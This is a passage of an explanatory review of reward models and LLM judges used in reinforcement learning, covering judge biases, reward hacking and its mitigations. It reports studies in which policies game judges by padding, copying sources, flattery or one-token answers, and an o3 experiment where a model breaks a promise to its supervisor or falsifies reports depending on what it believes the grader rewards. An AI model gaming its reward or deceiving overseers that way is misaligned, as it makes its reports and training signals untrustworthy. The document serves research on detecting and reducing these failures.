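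This is weaker evidence of a political leaning than it sounds. If a reward model scores the options similarly, the percentages are nearly equal, so they resemble those of any group whose answers are evenly spread and differ most from those of groups with strong shared views. Groups with more extreme political ideologies did match worse. The reward models were also old, and most of the data was gathered in 2024.

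Studies of chat models more often find a lean to the left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the policy recommendations of many language models. Chat models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning, while base models' recommendations leaned left more mildly. This suggests training after the base stage added to the lean, though the result depends on where GPT-4o-mini places the political centre.

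*PoliticsBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to find the political centre. Three judges with different political leanings rated control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left. A left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a supposedly balanced one 15.5. Either the judges place the centre differently from the test's designers, or the balanced answer was not quite balanced, and one control answer isn't enough to tell which. The researchers average the three judges' scores to reduce individual bias, but the judges agreed closely, and averaging can't remove an error that all three share.

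A model can have a political lean that doesn't affect every judgement it makes. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), judges scored whether other models treated two countries differently in the same conflict, and had to support each score with quotations. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly. The narrow task and the required quotations may have limited the effect of the judges' own political lean.

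Reward models' scores can also vary with language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested whether reward models score answers consistently across languages. The Qwen-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The researchers suspect that the base models' pretraining data caused the difference. This is plausible, because Skywork's mostly English comparisons would have made it favour English. For a Swiss community working in four national languages, the same advice could earn different rewards in German and in Romansh.

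### Length, formatting and flattery

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured superficial biases in 11 LLM judges and seven open reward models. The study started with pairs of answers where people had preferred one. A language model then rewrote both answers so that the worse one had a feature such as extra length, attractive formatting or agreement with the user, and the better one did not. To test position bias, the researchers only swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong.

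| Scorer | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | Does not apply |
| Reward model built on Tülu 3 8B | 30.8 | 40.4 | 20.5 | Does not apply |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, as a judge | 41.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 45.8 |

These figures overstate the effect of the features, because any rewriting will change some verdicts by chance. Across all tests of the Skywork model, 270 correct verdicts became wrong, but 200 wrong verdicts became right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old judge, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became right, an imbalance that clearly shows bias.

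The team also put a statement of gender or race, such as "I am a woman", in front of the better answer. The Skywork model then reversed 18% to 19% of its correct verdicts, and the Tülu-based model reversed 55% of its correct verdicts when the statement was about race. Some of these reversals may be a reasonable penalty for an irrelevant sentence. To separate that penalty from bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) included a neutral note, "software engineer", in their own tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

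Results on length bias depend heavily on the measure. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges, and all the values were below 0.011. Qwen3-8B scored 0.001, although padding had often misled it in the other study. Values this close to zero are hard to interpret, because even a judge that ignored length would show some correlation if the longer answers in a benchmark were often better. Deliberately padding an answer is the more relevant test for training, where a policy will try longer answers if they earn higher rewards.

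Developers usually correct for length bias by penalizing length in the reward, as in Rufus-Air, or by statistically adjusting the final scores, as in AlpacaEval 2. Letting the judge reason before its verdict also seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges were more robust to every bias tested when their thinking mode was on, and were particularly vulnerable to length bias when it was off.

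Formatting and flattery are harder to classify, because people sometimes like them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then asked both models and people to choose between the versions. Four reward models trained on Skywork's older data preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed with those choices. On vague answers and answers full of jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. LLM judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

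These biases come partly from the training comparisons. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time, so a reward model could learn to score lists higher. To counter this, the team generated new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature and added them to the training data. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on RewardBench. For flattery, though, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because these reward models already favored flattery less than people did.

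A community should therefore ask its members before correcting such a habit. If a reply about the father opened by saying that the question shows how much the writer cares, members would disagree about whether that was flattery or the kindest sentence in the answer.

### The order of the answers

Position bias affects judges that compare two answers in one prompt. Researchers measure it by swapping the answers and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 19.2. Qwen3-8B was also very consistent when it judged the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt without swapping the answers doesn't reveal this bias.

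Newer judges generally show less position bias, though the task still matters. Lukassen and colleagues found that five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the two responses swapped places. In Norman and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, swapping affected its verdict in 908 cases. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of those cases and the first slot both times in one.

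The standard correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, but this can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges from four families of older open models picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and each of those pairs became a tie. If most of the answers in a GRPO group tied, the policy would learn very little from the prompt. Pointwise scoring avoids the problem because it scores each answer separately.

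### Judges that favour their own kind

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of closely related models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. No judge scored its own text in this experiment, so the effect is a preference for answers from the judge's own model family.

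Familiarity probably explains much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each token in answers from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Some earlier evidence of self-preference is weaker than it seemed. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note that a judge often errs on questions it can't answer itself, whoever wrote the answers. When they accounted for this, only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that when judges preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference persisted where the judge did badly at the task, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

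Written criteria do not remove a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could also check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy, which is a concern for a charter that asks for kindness. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

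A judge can also favour a model that was trained on a related model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set, then had both teachers judge the two copies against each other. If each copy won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the leakage score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% above the average of 50. The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

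| Relation between the writer of the training answers and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was about zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect is not universal. Where it occurred, it was stronger on subjective questions such as writing than on mathematics. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the students apart 82% of the time, so the training had left a recognisable style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers supplied preferences for DPO rather than answers to imitate.

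### What comes with the components

A group that builds a reward therefore takes on values from at least two sources, the base model and the judge. Malik and colleagues advise building the reward model on the policy's own lineage, but the base model's leaning then acts twice, once through the starting point that the KL penalty keeps the policy near, and again through the reward. Using a ready-made Skywork model with a permissive licence instead means building on Qwen, the family whose preference for communion proved hardest to shift.

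A judge's self-preference does less direct harm in training than in tests, because a fixed bonus for the policy's model family cancels out within a GRPO group. A preference for familiar wording still affects which responses in the group score higher, so the policy will drift toward the judge's style, and repeated training can make the drift much larger.

If a group uses one model to write sample answers, score them in training and judge the final result against a competitor, the judge's bias does not cancel out in that final test, and the verdict will probably be too favourable to the group's own model. The Apertus developers used one model family as both generator and judge. A group can easily reduce the risk by keeping one unrelated judge out of training and using it only for the final comparison.

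### Whether instructions or data can override them

These inherited values would matter little if a charter in the judge's prompt could override them. Instructions may be enough to correct surface habits in the best judges. Lukassen and colleagues told every model to ignore the answers' order and length, and the 2026 LLM judges largely ignored the order. The team also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each verdict without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. Despite the same instruction, all eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Answers about dementia often have such a tone, so these cheaper models would be a poor choice for judging them.

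In a test by Li and colleagues on pairs that people had labelled, a debiasing prompt did not reduce preference leakage. The judge's excess errors were 17.8 without the prompt and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the excess errors to 7.3.

There is less evidence on values. Elle told reward models which social group to answer for, using three formats. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. These results are a reason to be wary of pasting a charter into a reward model's prompt. They are weaker evidence about LLM judges, which are trained to follow instructions, though a judge that follows instructions still has to interpret the charter's words.

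Training data has worked better. The roughly 100,000 comparisons that narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma would cost between $10,000 and $70,000 at the rates Skywork paid its annotators. Those comparisons were about general quality, and targeted ones can work faster. To check their method, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing with words such as "duty" and "obedience". The model then gave similar answers to reworded questions it had not seen. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* included two models that their developers had deliberately tuned, one to the right and one to the left, and the models' policy recommendations mostly leaned the intended way.

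Both examples changed what a model writes, though the first changed only one-word answers to one kind of question. They show that people can shift a base model's leanings when they know which one they want to change. A community worried about honesty and kindness can collect comparisons in which the two conflict, as they do for the father. The model it trains would still inherit the base model's leanings on questions that nobody thought to include.

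## How a model in training exploits its reward

Researchers test a reward model or judge on a fixed set of answers, but during training the answers keep changing. Each update makes highly scored answers more likely, including those scored highly by mistake. The training reward is therefore a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises without a matching improvement in the answers.

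### How a small error grows

Suppose a judge adds a small bonus to any answer about the widowed father that ends by wishing the family peace. The policy writes 16 answers of equal quality, and only one ends with the wish. Under GRPO, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The size of the bonus doesn't affect these values, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. After the update, the policy is slightly more likely to end with the wish, so more groups contain it, and each of those groups makes it more likely again.

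Real answers also differ in quality, and in any one group those differences may outweigh the bonus. But unlike random errors, the bonus does not cancel out over thousands of prompts. The policy does not have to have any information about the judge for this to happen.

The bias would barely affect the scorer's benchmark result. If one in 100 benchmark answers ends with such a wish, the bonus can affect only about 2% of the pairs. After training, nearly all of the model's answers might end with one. A scorer's error rate can therefore be far lower on collected answers than on answers from a policy trained against it.

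### The curve that rises and falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the true reward, so that they could compute it for any answer, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models for best-of-N selection. As N grew, the true reward of the selected answers followed a simple curve:

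true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

| Answers to choose from (N) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
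| About 148 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. At first, a higher score mostly means a better answer. Once selection has used up most of the real differences in quality, further gains come increasingly from the reward model's errors.

True reward peaks at d = a ÷ 2b. Halving b to 0.125 would move the peak from 2 to 4 and raise the best true reward from 1 to 2. In this formula, a more accurate reward model allows more optimisation before true reward declines, but does not prevent the decline.

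The constants come from small reward models of 2022 and do not carry over to current ones. Choosing among 24 million answers is impractical, but reinforcement learning can also move a policy far from its starting point. The more lasting problem is that drawing the curve requires a true reward, which a community training a model on its values does not have.

### Two verifiers for the same task

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI had no true reward, so they used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a stand-in. The panel judged answers by the same rubrics as the training verifier but had no influence on training.

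The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each experiment once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one, keeping the other settings the same. They chose the verifiers by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts from each field.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, science |
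|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The strong verifier is an open-weight model, and a version with a sixth of its parameters was nearly as accurate. That is encouraging for groups with little money, but the team did not train a policy against the smaller version.

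Every 25 training steps, the team checked which criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the verifier newly credits three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject only the one weighted 3, the exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science with the strong verifier. Using larger policies didn't reduce the problem. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

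The rise alone does not prove that the policy learned to mislead the weak verifier. A verifier that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria at every check, and these mistaken credits make up more of the new credit once the policy has run out of easy improvements. The scores that GPT-4.1 gave on 1,000 HealthBench questions are better evidence of harm.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
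|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of what it had gained, based on the paper's scores (the paper's text puts the loss at a quarter). The weak verifier's reward kept rising throughout, so the decline wasn't visible from that reward alone.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, using a score that weighs passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong verifier was as good as the panel and only four to six points better than the weak verifier, whose reward became misleading.

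### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The team collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and used language models to sort them by cause. The three main causes were about equally common, and each could arise with a rubric for the question about the father.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an answer that meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a warning about fresh grief and a way to respond to it; the answer only gives the warning |
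| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer suggests talking about the wedding; the verifier infers a warning about grief |
| Accepting something on the same topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for words the person could say; the answer discusses the importance of good communication |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So better verifiers seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The second type may be especially common with criteria about values, since people often show kindness without saying so.

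### A signal for when to stop

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write ten answers, and measured how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

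gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the tokens in an answer typically have a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap close to zero means that the policy now tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

The gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak verifiers, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with weak verifiers, using the gap to decide when to stop lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak. These losses are fairly small, but the gap takes little compute and needs no outside judge.

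In the same test, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it could see the rubric, roughly twice the highest reward that policies trained with the weak verifier reached without seeing it. Many of the criteria state facts that an answer should contain, so seeing the rubric reveals part of the answer. A charter reveals much less about any particular answer.

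The gap also assumes that answers written to the rubric are good ones, and this assumption failed even with the strong verifier.

### Good scores from a lopsided rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the three panel models to compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it rated the answers without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

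| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A more accurate verifier could not have prevented this, because the fault lay largely in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell slightly. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

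These are correlations, and the team did not train with a rebalanced rubric to confirm the cause. The judges without rubrics had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, both of which penalize padding, and pay special attention to false claims. Different instructions might have produced a closer result, and no people compared the answers. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

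The size of the effect varied with the verifier and the questions. In medicine, one judge's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. When the full panel rated the strong medical model's answers to HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

The study covers medical and scientific answers, but a rubric listing everything a kind reply to the father's family should mention would carry the same risk. The self-internalization gap would not reveal the problem. It kept closing until the end of the strong runs because the policy was getting better at following the rubric.

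### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The first judge applies the rubric and gives the clean score. The second adds a bonus of 1 if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for eight runs in total. They dated the start of hacking to the step when two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the full reward and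 the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On the instruction-following data, the policy began to exploit the bonus for particular words at step 116, for layout at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. On HealthBench, hacking began at steps 68, 91 and 460. In the other two runs, the policy may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

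In both datasets, the more the feature tended to occur in successful answers rather than unsuccessful ones, the earlier the hacking began. The team measured this tendency over the first 60 steps as the odds of seeing the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. Hacking started within about 120 steps where this ratio was just over 1, but took more than 450 where it was a little above 0.5. Six runs are not many, but the pattern makes sense because training on the genuine part of the reward also reinforces any habit that good answers happen to share.

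This could be a problem for a community that rewards kindness. Good answers to the father's question probably contain warm phrases more often than bad ones do. If a judge gives a little extra credit for the phrases themselves, the policy may learn to use them early in training, while its advice is also improving and the rising reward seems to reflect that improvement.

Hacking also damaged the skills that training was supposed to improve. The table gives benchmark scores after separate training on each dataset and omits the two runs without hacking.

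| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | |
| Bonus for blessings | | 43.2 |

A general chat benchmark might have missed some of this. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The self-praising model trained on HealthBench did drop, from 10.6 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's LLM judge rewards some of the same habits.

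CHERRL records when hacking starts, so it can be used to test detection methods. The team built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing data. It reads training logs and tries to find the step where hacking began. It gets only the step number, prompt, answer and score, which a community would also have. The clean score that makes hacking easy to see in CHERRL would not exist in a real run.

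The planted biases are also cruder than real ones. A bonus of 0.5 is very large, since the team counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success, and a real judge may have dozens of weaker preferences that partly cancel out. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how hacking can develop than of how soon it would appear with an ordinary judge.

### Copying the source

Retrieval systems look up relevant documents, and a language model then answers from them. Developers want the answers to be faithful, meaning that the documents support them. These experiments measure that support and whether the answers are correct, so they don't measure a value, even though *faithful* sounds like one.

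*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a common reward for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the documents. A policy can raise this reward by copying sentences from the documents, since the documents support their own sentences. Every standard training method in the comparison raised the reward, but two LLM judges that compared whole answers preferred none of the resulting models to the original.

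Blocking one shortcut led to others. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions and gave shorter, emptier answers. A direct penalty on copying led the policy to refuse most questions.

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, November 2026) found a similar pattern. Nagori trained policies on measures of word overlap that take little compute, in place of the criteria LLM judges use. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the trained policies answered 21% correctly in their own words, compared with 51% for the original models. Across twelve policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge without a reference answer would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

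Copying did harm mainly when it replaced the answer. If a policy answered first and then copied, the answer was still right, but the reader had extra text to get through. A penalty for bad formatting, intended as a fix, increased copying instead. Policies with the penalty copied at a rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for policies whose outputs Nagori had only cleaned up.

Nagori's policies were trained on word overlap, never on the judges' scores, so the study is stronger evidence that judges can approve of hacked answers than that policies learn to deceive judges. Still, a community might easily build a similar reward by asking a judge how well an answer reflects the community's charter. Quoting the charter would then be an easy way to score well, regardless of what the answer advised the father's family to do.

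### Passing without an answer

Some exploits need hardly any text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges can pass an answer that consists only of a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:", even when they have a correct reference answer to compare it with, which normally makes judging easier. A policy that happened to produce such an answer could get reward without attempting the question. Anyone reading the answers would notice at once, but the problem would not be visible from the reward alone.

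Odd text can also appear in answers that otherwise look normal. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models that learned to write stories from their own verdicts began inserting stray non-English tokens. One story about a small-town reporter breaks into a string of symbols midway through its first sentence.

Using a model as its own judge creates a further problem, because it has the same blind spots when judging as when answering. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it has just read does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct. Training on those verdicts can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. It is also hard to tell persuasive advice about the father from good advice.

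### Following the grader

The policies in these experiments could exploit a reward without having any concept of it. A more capable model might learn that something is grading it and act on what it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking with two examples. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming task because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its developers intended.

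A model that behaves well may therefore still be seeking reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that was aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

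Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a programming task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the copy broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

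This is the only experiment in this group that tests a value, and its results should worry anyone who plans to reward values. When the late version believed the grader would reward honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. Testing only that condition would have suggested that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

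For a broader check, the team used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the late version followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership more often than the early version did. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

The results measure how much the model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader, which is different from how often it mentions a grader. In the team's targeted tests, the early and late versions both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of cases. Earlier work by OpenAI, however, found that this reasoning became more common as capabilities training went on. By the end of that training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in training.

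The method has weaknesses. The invented documents made honesty more prominent generally, and both sets reduced the early version's promise-breaking below its original level. The promise test also resembled situations in the documents. Comparing the two copies removes some of these effects, but all the evidence of change over training comes from a single run of one company's model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December 2026, applied the same method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is probably much less capable than o3 and had less reinforcement learning, so both results could be right. Alternatively, something particular to the o3 run could have produced the effect. One course project is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but its author has published the code, documents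 and outputs, so others can check it.

RLVR did change Olmo in a related way. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3* compares Olmo 3 Think 32B with version 3.1, which differs only by about three more weeks of RLVR. The later version's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test roughly twice as often. At least at this scale, a model can evidently recognize a test without following the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This might help explain why the two models differ.

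A community is far more likely to train a model like Olmo than one like o3, so the failed replication is the more relevant precedent. But in that replication the reward came mostly from programs that check the model's output, and none of these studies ran the same test on a model trained to satisfy a judge of its values.

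## Methods that reduce reward hacking

The policies in those experiments raised the reward, as they were trained to do. Developers can try to reduce reward hacking by changing what the reward measures, how a judge compares answers, or how much a single score can change the policy. Most tests so far use medical or scientific questions, where a judge can check facts, and most teams ran each configuration only once.

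### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every step. If one criterion for the question about the widowed father rewards acknowledging the family's distress, the policy can learn a stock sympathetic opening that earns those points every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such habits earn points less reliably by leaving a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable.

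The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts that averaged nearly 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini set the reward. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
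|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria barely changed the best score, but it slowed the later decline without stopping it. In science, the run with half the criteria hidden still lost 16 points between its peak and step 600. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model scoring 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with criteria hidden. The method therefore mainly helps groups that can't tell when to stop training.

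The smaller gains may be noise. For a four-billion-parameter model in medicine, hiding half the criteria raised the late average from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1. The two-point medical gain in the table comes from a single run. So does the seven-point gain in science, though it is harder to dismiss as noise.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. The team tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a unit. This beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gap is measured against the weak repeat run, and grouping scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of runs with those settings.

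Dropout requires changing about one line of code and adds no judge calls. It needs a long rubric because the software always keeps at least three criteria, so the four-criterion rubric for the father's question could lose only one at a time. Dropout also cannot add missing criteria or make the judge more accurate. With half the criteria hidden, there were still 37% of the medical criteria for which GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude did not.

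### Attacking the rubric before training

A group can look for criteria missing from a rubric before the policy exploits the gaps. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France will pass an answer that places Paris in Asia. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms the fault, and another model call revises the criteria. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid requirements intact.

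On nine sets of answer pairs, scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the originals, and the repaired rubrics were hardly longer. When the attacking model described possible faults without writing an answer, accuracy was only 71.7%, so having it write concrete bad answers seems to help.

The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 chatbot prompts, using eight GPUs. Qwen2.5-7B won 28.9% of its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics, and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. Each run had fewer than 50 updates, so the results show that the repaired rubrics were better but barely test whether they would still work in longer training. The rewards and the final judgments also came from related models, GPT-4.1-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 respectively.

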